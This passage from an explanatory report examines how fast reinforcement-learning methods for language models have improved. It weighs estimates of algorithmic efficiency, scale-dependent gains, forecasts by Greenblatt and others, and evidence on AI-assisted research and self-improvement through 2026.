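| Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone study | The most capable models, without distilled ones | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 (80% interval around a forecast of 20 for the next year) |
| Anson Ho's guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

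### Why none of these is a rate for RL

Estimating the rate of algorithmic progress in RL would require data on the RL compute of many models released over several years, which developers rarely publish. The missing data can also inflate estimates of overall algorithmic progress. Suppose an old model used 100 units of compute for pre-training and almost none for RL. A new model uses 100 units for each and performs as well as the old recipe would with 600 units. The new model used 200 units in total, so the true efficiency multiplier is 3. If the dataset records only pre-training compute, the measured multiplier is 6 because the 100 units used for RL are left out.

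The Rosetta Stone study has a related problem because its value of k comes from non-reasoning Llama models, while every model that advanced its capability frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. If RL compute raises capability at a different rate from pre-training compute, as Ord's analysis suggests, the difference ends up in b as an apparent change in algorithmic quality.

Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. In the data Scher used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it didn't. Its training compute was the same in both cases, so a method that counts only training compute wrongly attributes the entire gain of about nine points to better training.

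Scher replies to this kind of objection that reasoning training is a real algorithmic advance, just as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) was. Shah counters that training compute was only a stand-in for the cost of an ability, and that it stops being a good one when users pay for long answers. Shah's point matters more for measuring RL methods, because models trained with different recipes can give answers of different lengths.

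Better data also confounds these estimates. Epoch AI now thinks most of the measured progress may come from data, citing the shift from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text and the billions of dollars that companies spend on data, including RL environments. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to explain by the differences in their algorithms. If better RL environments account for part of the recent gains, the estimates attribute to algorithms some progress that came from buying better training tasks.

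Estimates specific to post-training are few and weak. The main one Ho knew of in February 2026 was a figure of 3 times a year in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls the figure informal and doesn't explain it. Ho also lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as if they had used about 10 times more training compute, and a 2023 estimate of 5 to 30 times for individual post-training techniques. Those are one-time gains, so they can't be converted into annual rates. He concludes that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

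### Two changes behind most of the pre-training gains

Even the pre-training rate may be a poor measure of how often researchers find better methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small models, changed components such as the activation function and the optimizer one at a time, and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

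The savings also overlapped, as they did in the ScaleRL tests. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a total gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

Most of the factor of 22,000 was therefore missing at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation by training LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. A tenfold increase in compute reduced avoidable prediction error by about 19% for the Transformer and about 14% for the LSTM. The Transformer's compute multiplier over the LSTM therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Reverting several newer Transformer components to older versions barely changed how quickly error fell as compute grew.

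The other large scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. The original rule, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, recommended too little text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule corrected this, and the benefit is largest for the biggest training runs. Extending both effects to a typical large run of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP, gives the following breakdown:

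| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total gain, on a log scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Correct division between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. If so, much of the apparently steady progress since 2017 came from running the same few inventions with more compute.

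The main objection is that the estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions reach about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute tested. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the LSTM's result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain in every version, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more robust than the total.

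The scale-dependence finding could still be wrong if the LSTMs were poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning might narrow the gap with Transformers. They also ran no experiments on training data. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain why models kept improving over the past year while training compute grew little. Epoch AI thinks better data is a more plausible explanation.

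If the finding holds, the choice of reference method can determine whether an estimate shows any progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that adopts mixture-of-experts Transformers and then only adds compute. Its algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. That factor may not be constant, because Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute.

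Forethought, apparently using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, also calculates how much efficiency would have improved without larger training runs. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold at the compute developers actually used, but would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that slower growth would still have come from the Transformer.

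### Byrnes's lower estimate

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same evidence. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, other than the Transformer itself and the corrected division of compute, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate combines a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for five other components, and a guess of 2 for everything the Gundlach study left out.

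As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes suggests this drop could combine factors of 6 from hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from faster software and 8 from better data. These multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit his account, so they show only that the account is possible. He also says he is not an expert on training language models.

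If a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses may fall from 60% to 40% until engineers improve the software. Byrnes argues that counting this recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would double-count the new chips, and that such gains are limited because utilization can't exceed 100%. The same limit applies to asynchronous RL training, so it can't keep doubling efficiency every year.

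Byrnes puts RL with automatic checks in a separate category of changes that can't really be measured as efficiency gains. That makes sense for the decision to use RL at all, since some abilities might be impossible to get from pre-training at any realistic scale. It is less convincing for improvements within RL, because researchers can compare two recipes on the same base model.

### Could RL follow the same pattern?

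RL progress might also consist of a few changes that matter more as compute grows and many small ones that don't. Forethought thinks this is likely but finds no conclusive evidence and no clean measurement of how RL's compute multiplier changes with scale. We therefore have to infer any answer from experiments run for other purposes.

The benefit of switching to RL with automatic checks probably depends on scale. The method needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, so it would have achieved very little with GPT-2. Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from each increase in RL compute also suggests scale dependence, as does the fact that larger batches and longer rollouts help only in long runs.

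Changes to the loss function look more like the minor Transformer components, since swapping one loss for another in the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a compute multiplier in RL can also rise as the weaker recipe nears its ceiling, even without a change comparable to the Transformer. Epoch AI cites ScaleRL's comparison of recipes as an example of scale-dependence, but instability in the weaker recipes may explain part of that dependence.

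If the main RL gains depend on scale, rates measured in 2024 and 2025 would be a poor guide to later years. Suppose an RL method's efficiency multiplier doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's roughly does. While RL compute was growing tenfold every four months, measured efficiency would have risen eightfold a year with no new ideas. When RL compute grows only fourfold a year, the same method adds a factor of about 1.5 a year. A forecaster could mistake this slowdown for a collapse in research productivity.

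Testing this would be harder than it was for pre-training. Forethought points out that the main benefit of RL may be better performance on tasks unlike those in training, for which there is no agreed measure. RL also comes after data selection and pre-training, so an experiment would have to control for many more choices.

### What older RL research can tell us

Before language models, researchers used deep RL mostly to train agents for video games and simulated robots. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used published training curves to find how many samples, or steps of experience, successive algorithms needed to reach a fixed score. The number of samples fell exponentially, but at very different rates:

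| Task | Time for sample efficiency to double | Equivalent factor per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atari games | 10 to 18 months | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Simulated robots, given exact positions and speeds | 5 to 24 months | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| Simulated robots, given only images | 4 to 9 months | 2.5 to 8 |

These rates resemble the pre-training estimates, but they are measured in samples instead of compute. Tuning an existing Atari algorithm for small amounts of data made it more than ten times as sample-efficient, mainly by updating the network more often for each sample. Dorner cites one such version that used 32 times more compute per sample. If it needed a tenth of the samples, its total compute roughly tripled, so it became less compute-efficient despite using far fewer samples.

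Generating rollouts from a language model takes a lot of compute, so needing fewer of them saves compute unless the extra updates cancel the saving. The methods carry over less well, because almost all of the gains Dorner found came from algorithms that reuse old samples many times, and RL for language models can collapse when the rollouts are too old. The older agents also usually started with no knowledge of their task, while a language model starts with what it learned in pre-training.

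The uneven timing of progress may be more relevant than the rates. Sample efficiency on Atari barely improved in 2016, then rose quickly after a new family of methods appeared in 2017. Some later gains came simply from researchers starting to tune their methods for small amounts of data. Large AI companies may have made similar gains when RL became a major expense. Dorner expects diminishing returns from this kind of tuning, and settings that work for one task often don't transfer to another.

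Short trends like these can't continue for long. On one simulated walking task, sample efficiency doubled every five months. Dorner calculates that, at this rate, an agent would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years.

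## The case for and against rapid near-term gains

Forecasters disagree about whether better RL methods could soon make AI progress much faster. Progress is already fast and RL methods already contribute to it, so the claim needs to be that better RL methods alone will push progress above its existing trend by about 2028. An improvement that only keeps the trend going wouldn't count, nor would a jump from more RL compute, a better base model or better training tasks.

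### What a gain is worth in time

To compare a compute multiplier with the trend, we can ask how long ordinary progress would take to deliver the same gain. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year and larger training runs multiply it by about 3.5. Together, these would increase effective compute about 16-fold a year. At that rate, an m-fold gain equals log m / log 16 years of ordinary progress.

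| Gain in effective compute | Time ordinary progress would take |
| --- | --- |
| 1.2 times | 24 days |
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 4 times | 6 months |
| 10 times | 10 months |

The conversion depends on Greenblatt's figure of 4.5 for annual algorithmic progress, which he reached mostly by eye. If the trend is faster, the same gain equals fewer months of progress. With Anson Ho's guess of 10 for algorithms, effective compute would grow 35-fold a year, and a fourfold gain would equal less than five months of progress. With the older pre-training estimate of about 3, it would equal about seven months.

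A one-off gain moves a developer forward, but progress then continues at its old rate. The trend is 16-fold growth in effective compute per year, so a developer would need 32-fold growth (16^1.25 = 32), or one extra doubling, to progress a quarter faster than the trend for a year.

### Why a gain in RL counts for less

The table assumes that the gain applies to all training compute, but an RL method affects only the RL part. Suppose RL takes a share s of the compute for training a model, and a new method makes RL m times more efficient. The same model then needs 1 − s for pre-training and s/m for RL, so the developer saves this share of the total:

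s − s/m = s(1 − 1/m)

If RL accounts for 10% of total compute and a new method makes it 10 times more efficient, total compute falls by 9%. That is an overall efficiency gain of 1 / 0.91, or 1.10 times, which ordinary progress delivers in about 12 days. Even a method that eliminated RL compute entirely would save only 10%.

This estimate is too pessimistic for a developer who would rather improve its model than reduce its spending. With the same RL compute, the developer can reach performance that used to take m times as much. Matching that with the old method would take 1 − s + sm times the original total compute. In the example that is 1.9 times, which is worth nearly three months. But 1.9 is too high, because extra pre-training might have produced some of the same improvement with less compute. The true value should lie between the two estimates.

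| RL's share of training compute | Gain in RL efficiency | Compute saved for the same model | Low estimate of time gained | High estimate of time gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4 times | 7.5% | 0.3 months | 1.1 months |
| 10% | 10 times | 9% | 0.4 months | 2.8 months |
| 50% | 4 times | 37.5% | 2.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 50% | 10 times | 45% | 2.6 months | 7.4 months |
| 100% | 4 times | 75% | 6 months | 6 months |
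| 100% | 10 times | 90% | 10 months | 10 months |

With an even split between RL and pre-training, replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO (a multiplier of about 1.2) would be worth roughly 12 days. SDPO's multiplier of about 3.2 would be worth two to three months if it held for frontier models and every kind of task. Even on the high estimate, running 25% above trend for a year would require at least a threefold gain in RL efficiency, on top of what RL research already adds to the trend.

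### Reasons to expect a jump

The leading companies began RL on this scale only in late 2024, and in mid-2025 a rounding error in the output layer was still holding back common recipes. Researchers had studied pre-training for years by then but had spent less time on RL at this scale, so it would be a little surprising if RL had no other faults of that size.

Companies may also lose a lot of efficiency to mistakes. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that a company gets only one or a few attempts at a training run of the largest size, often on a new cluster. By the time its engineers have learned to train well at that size, the company is moving to a larger one. He therefore expects some easy gains to remain even after compute stops growing. He doubts they exceed a factor of four, because a company losing more than that could train at a quarter of the size until it fixed the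 problems.

The incentive to make RL more efficient has grown with its share of compute. R1-Zero's RL took about 4% as much compute as its pre-training, so a tenfold gain in RL efficiency would have saved a little over 3% of the total. With an even split, the same gain would save 45%. Companies have had a strong financial reason to work on RL efficiency only since their RL runs became large.

Pre-training research may help too. A better network design or optimizer can reduce the compute needed both to generate rollouts and to learn from them. In a May 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expected pre-training gains to mostly transfer, though he called this very unclear because RL is such a different way of learning. Better base models also gain more from each unit of RL compute, as in the chess experiments. However, forecasters already count most of these gains in the pre-training trend,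 so counting them again as RL progress would overstate the total.

### How much AI systems add to the research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which Claude must speed up the training code for a small model, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

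Gains that large are possible only when the starting code is far below its maximum efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that code already running at 50% of that maximum can improve only twofold. Large RL systems waste a lot of chip time, so AI engineers could still speed them up considerably, but asynchronous training has already recovered part of that waste.

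Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open research question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is often true of small RL studies as well.

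For RL methods, the compute needed to check an idea matters most. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt argues that AI systems do extremely well on software tasks that they can check themselves quickly, because they can keep trying until the tests pass. Writing a fast version of a known loss function is one such task, but he gives finding out how much staleness a large asynchronous run can tolerate as an example of work that needs expensive experiments. Building RL environments falls in between, since nobody has an easy way to check whether an environment is sound.

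Greenblatt also asked an AI system to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well. He judged that its progress would have taken a strong professional between a few days and a little over a week. It spent most of its time on small adjustments, and was poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them. The automated search over GRPO variants had a similarly modest result.

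To estimate how much all this speeds up AI progress, Greenblatt uses a simple formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He assumes that research output grows with the speed of researchers to the power 0.55 and with the compute for experiments to the power 0.45. He also assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one third from larger training runs. If compute stays the same, then

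speed of AI progress = 2/3 × (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 + 1/3

His best guess in April 2026 was that AI tools helped Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did everything 1.55 times faster. The formula then gives progress 1.18 times as fast, or about two extra months of progress per year across every part of AI development. Some of this gain is already in the trend, because companies also had useful AI tools in 2025.

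In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median respondent reported a much larger effect, claiming to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. If that meant a true fourfold speed-up, Greenblatt's formula would give 1.75, or about 1.3 to 2.1 with the other exponents he considers plausible. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is also sceptical, and cites a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. People also shift towards tasks where AI helps most, so asking how long their work would have taken without AI overstates the speed-up.

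### Why the trend may already include the next advance

The main argument against a jump comes from Greenblatt's September 2025 Redwood Research post on training environments. He argues that people inside AI companies can nearly always see an advance coming that feels large enough to break the trend. But the trend is the combined effect of such advances, and progress would have slowed without them. We should therefore expect to see promising new RL methods even if progress merely continues at its usual rate.

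His argument was about better environments, but it applies equally to better algorithms. A company that moves researchers onto RL efficiency takes them away from other work that was probably almost as useful. Companies have always shifted effort between areas, so the past trend already includes the gains from doing so.

Greenblatt counts perhaps two massive breaks from trend in about 20 years. One is large-scale deep learning, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet. The other, less certainly, is generative pre-training, starting with GPT-1. At one break per decade, the chance of at least one in a two-year period is about 18%. He is also sympathetic to rates of one every 20 years or one every seven, which would make the chance 10% or 25%. Only some of these breaks would come from RL methods.

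A smaller break from the trend would still be enough for the claim, though, and the argument from trends is weaker against that possibility. In early 2024, a forecast based on trends would have missed the effect of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that these models brought a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times faster than earlier ones. Greenblatt accepts that they probably caused somewhat above-trend progress in 2025. But that progress came from companies adopting RL with automatic checks on a large scale, which they can do only once, so more efficient RL would have to produce another acceleration of its own.

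The scarcity of compute for large tests is a more practical obstacle. The ScaleRL experiments showed that short tests can miss the methods that matter most in long runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. By that estimate, the rest could have covered at most nine tests as large as all the final runs combined. If AI systems suggest ideas faster than compute grows, more of those ideas will have to wait to be tested.

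### How Greenblatt's forecasts changed

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for very fast progress that year. RL still used little compute, so companies could quickly expand it and use it to train models on autonomous programming tasks. He gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. By May, he guessed that companies had the compute for about 30 times more RL than OpenAI had used for o3, and he expected much more algorithmic progress to still be possible after they had used that compute.

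Greenblatt conceded in the same year that there was no great public evidence of substantial recent improvements in RL algorithms. Many papers claimed them, but he found the results hard to trust. He inferred that companies had probably made substantial gains anyway, because more efficient RL was so valuable to them. The inference is fair, but the value of such gains is weak evidence of their size. Any gains the companies had already made also contributed to the trend he was measuring.

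In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that he had seen no very large jump in AI progress, despite large increases in RL. He was following METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. He wrote that very fast progress might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, but METR measured a little over 2 hours. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, but he thought a one-time bump from o3 could explain the difference. He lowered his earlier estimate of 25% to about 15% and forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

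That forecast turned out too slow. By early 2026, Greenblatt estimated the doubling time for 2025 as a whole at about three and a half months, and Claude Opus 4.5, Codex 5.2 and Opus 4.6 had all done better than he expected. In an April 2026 post about software tasks, written for Redwood Research, he raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to a little under 30%, nearly double his previous figure and slightly above his original one.

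His reasons for the change give little support to the claim about RL methods. He had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because he thought 2025 had benefited from easy gains in RL. He still partly believed this, but now expected 2026 to be faster because of a large increase in training compute, which he thought would probably go mostly to pre-training. He also expected gains from better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it divide up a long task, run code and check the results. Finally, he now thought RL worked better on easily checked tasks than he had previously believed, but he didn't name any better algorithm.

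### What happened in 2026

Epoch AI's April 2026 study found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of ability: its own index of many benchmarks, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and WeirdML, a machine-learning test. The study fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted later models' results. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models.

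Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training hasn't targeted such conditions. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where RL works best. RL therefore probably contributed to the acceleration, although WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The study can't separate the effect of better RL methods from that of more RL, because companies increased RL, gave models more inference compute and began training them to write out their reasoning at about the same time. The acceleration it found dates from 2024, so it doesn't show that progress sped up again in 2026.

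OpenAI's models seem to allow a cleaner comparison. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training and RL compute alone. Greenblatt thought o3 probably used a somewhat newer base model, GPT-4.1. If Kourabi and Patel are right, pre-training didn't cause those gains, but more RL compute or better tasks could have. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and Greenblatt suspects it also had to build many new environments.

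The causes of the gains in Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most striking release of the spring, are still disputed. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. The company kept the details secret, so the advance could have been in RL, pre-training or something else. Just before the announcement, Greenblatt wrote in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that he expected the new generation of models to benefit mainly from larger or better pre-training.

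Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, has a different explanation for the model's largest improvement, which was in finding and exploiting security flaws. He suspects that Anthropic trained it seriously on cyberattack tasks for the first time. Such tasks suit RL very well because checking that an attack worked is far easier than devising one. He expects other developers to match the result within about a year by building similar environments, even with existing open models. If he is right, RL can produce very fast gains in one subject without a new method. However, he had no inside information and calls the idea highly speculative.

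These explanations can all be partly true. A larger base model could account for the broad, moderate gains, and new training tasks for the jump in security. Anthropic may even have made a large advance in RL efficiency, which would also fit its brief statement. Outsiders can't tell from the finished model which of these contributed.

In June, Anthropic reported that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every four months, compared with seven months in the earlier trend. It also said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it acknowledges that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. These figures are good evidence that AI has changed how the company does research, but we can learn little from them about RL methods, because the code is used in every part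 of the company's work and the doubling time depends on everything that goes into a model.

In the Mythos system card, Anthropic treats a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress as the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and it estimated that reaching this would take roughly ten times more uplift from AI than it had observed. Greenblatt thinks that estimate is far too high, since by his formula it would be enough for researchers to work about 5.3 times faster. But he put the actual speed-up at only about 1.55 times, so he agreed with Anthropic that AI assistance had not doubled the rate of progress.

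Another way to look for acceleration is to count discoveries. In August 2026, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for a change of slope around January 2026. The discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat, but the discovery of optimizations had not sped up dramatically. If AI systems were already finding many better training methods, we might expect a clearer acceleration in optimizations. However, METR could count only public discoveries, and a company with a much more efficient RL method would have good reason to keep it private.

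In September, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's contribution to research could keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. In their model, more capable AI makes research more productive, which improves algorithms and so makes the next AI more capable. They calculate that this loop would keep progress accelerating if each extra point on Epoch AI's index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared.

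The 15% threshold is roughly the gain in research productivity per index point needed to keep progress steady as new ideas get harder to find. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and the threshold implies that research effort has to roughly double each time efficiency does. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, 4.5 points nearly double it (1.15^4.5 ≈ 1.9). At 9%, they raise it by less than half, so more researchers and chips have to make up the rest.

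A result below the threshold doesn't rule out above-trend progress, because companies are still adding staff and compute, and AI's contribution comes on top of both. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising. But their calculation treats AI research as a single activity, so it can't show whether RL methods are improving faster than the rest. Answering that question would require data on how scores rise with RL compute and how much compute companies use for post-training. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for RL remain largely unpublished.

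They also describe how progress could speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that both use compute, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Efficiency rises quickly at first, but the other process soon accounts for nearly all the compute, so further gains in the first save little. This could happen with RL and pre-training if AI systems turn out to be much better at improving RL. If compute were initially split evenly between the two, making RL ten times more efficient would achieve 90% of the saving possible from improving RL alone, and a developer would then have to improve pre-training to save much more.
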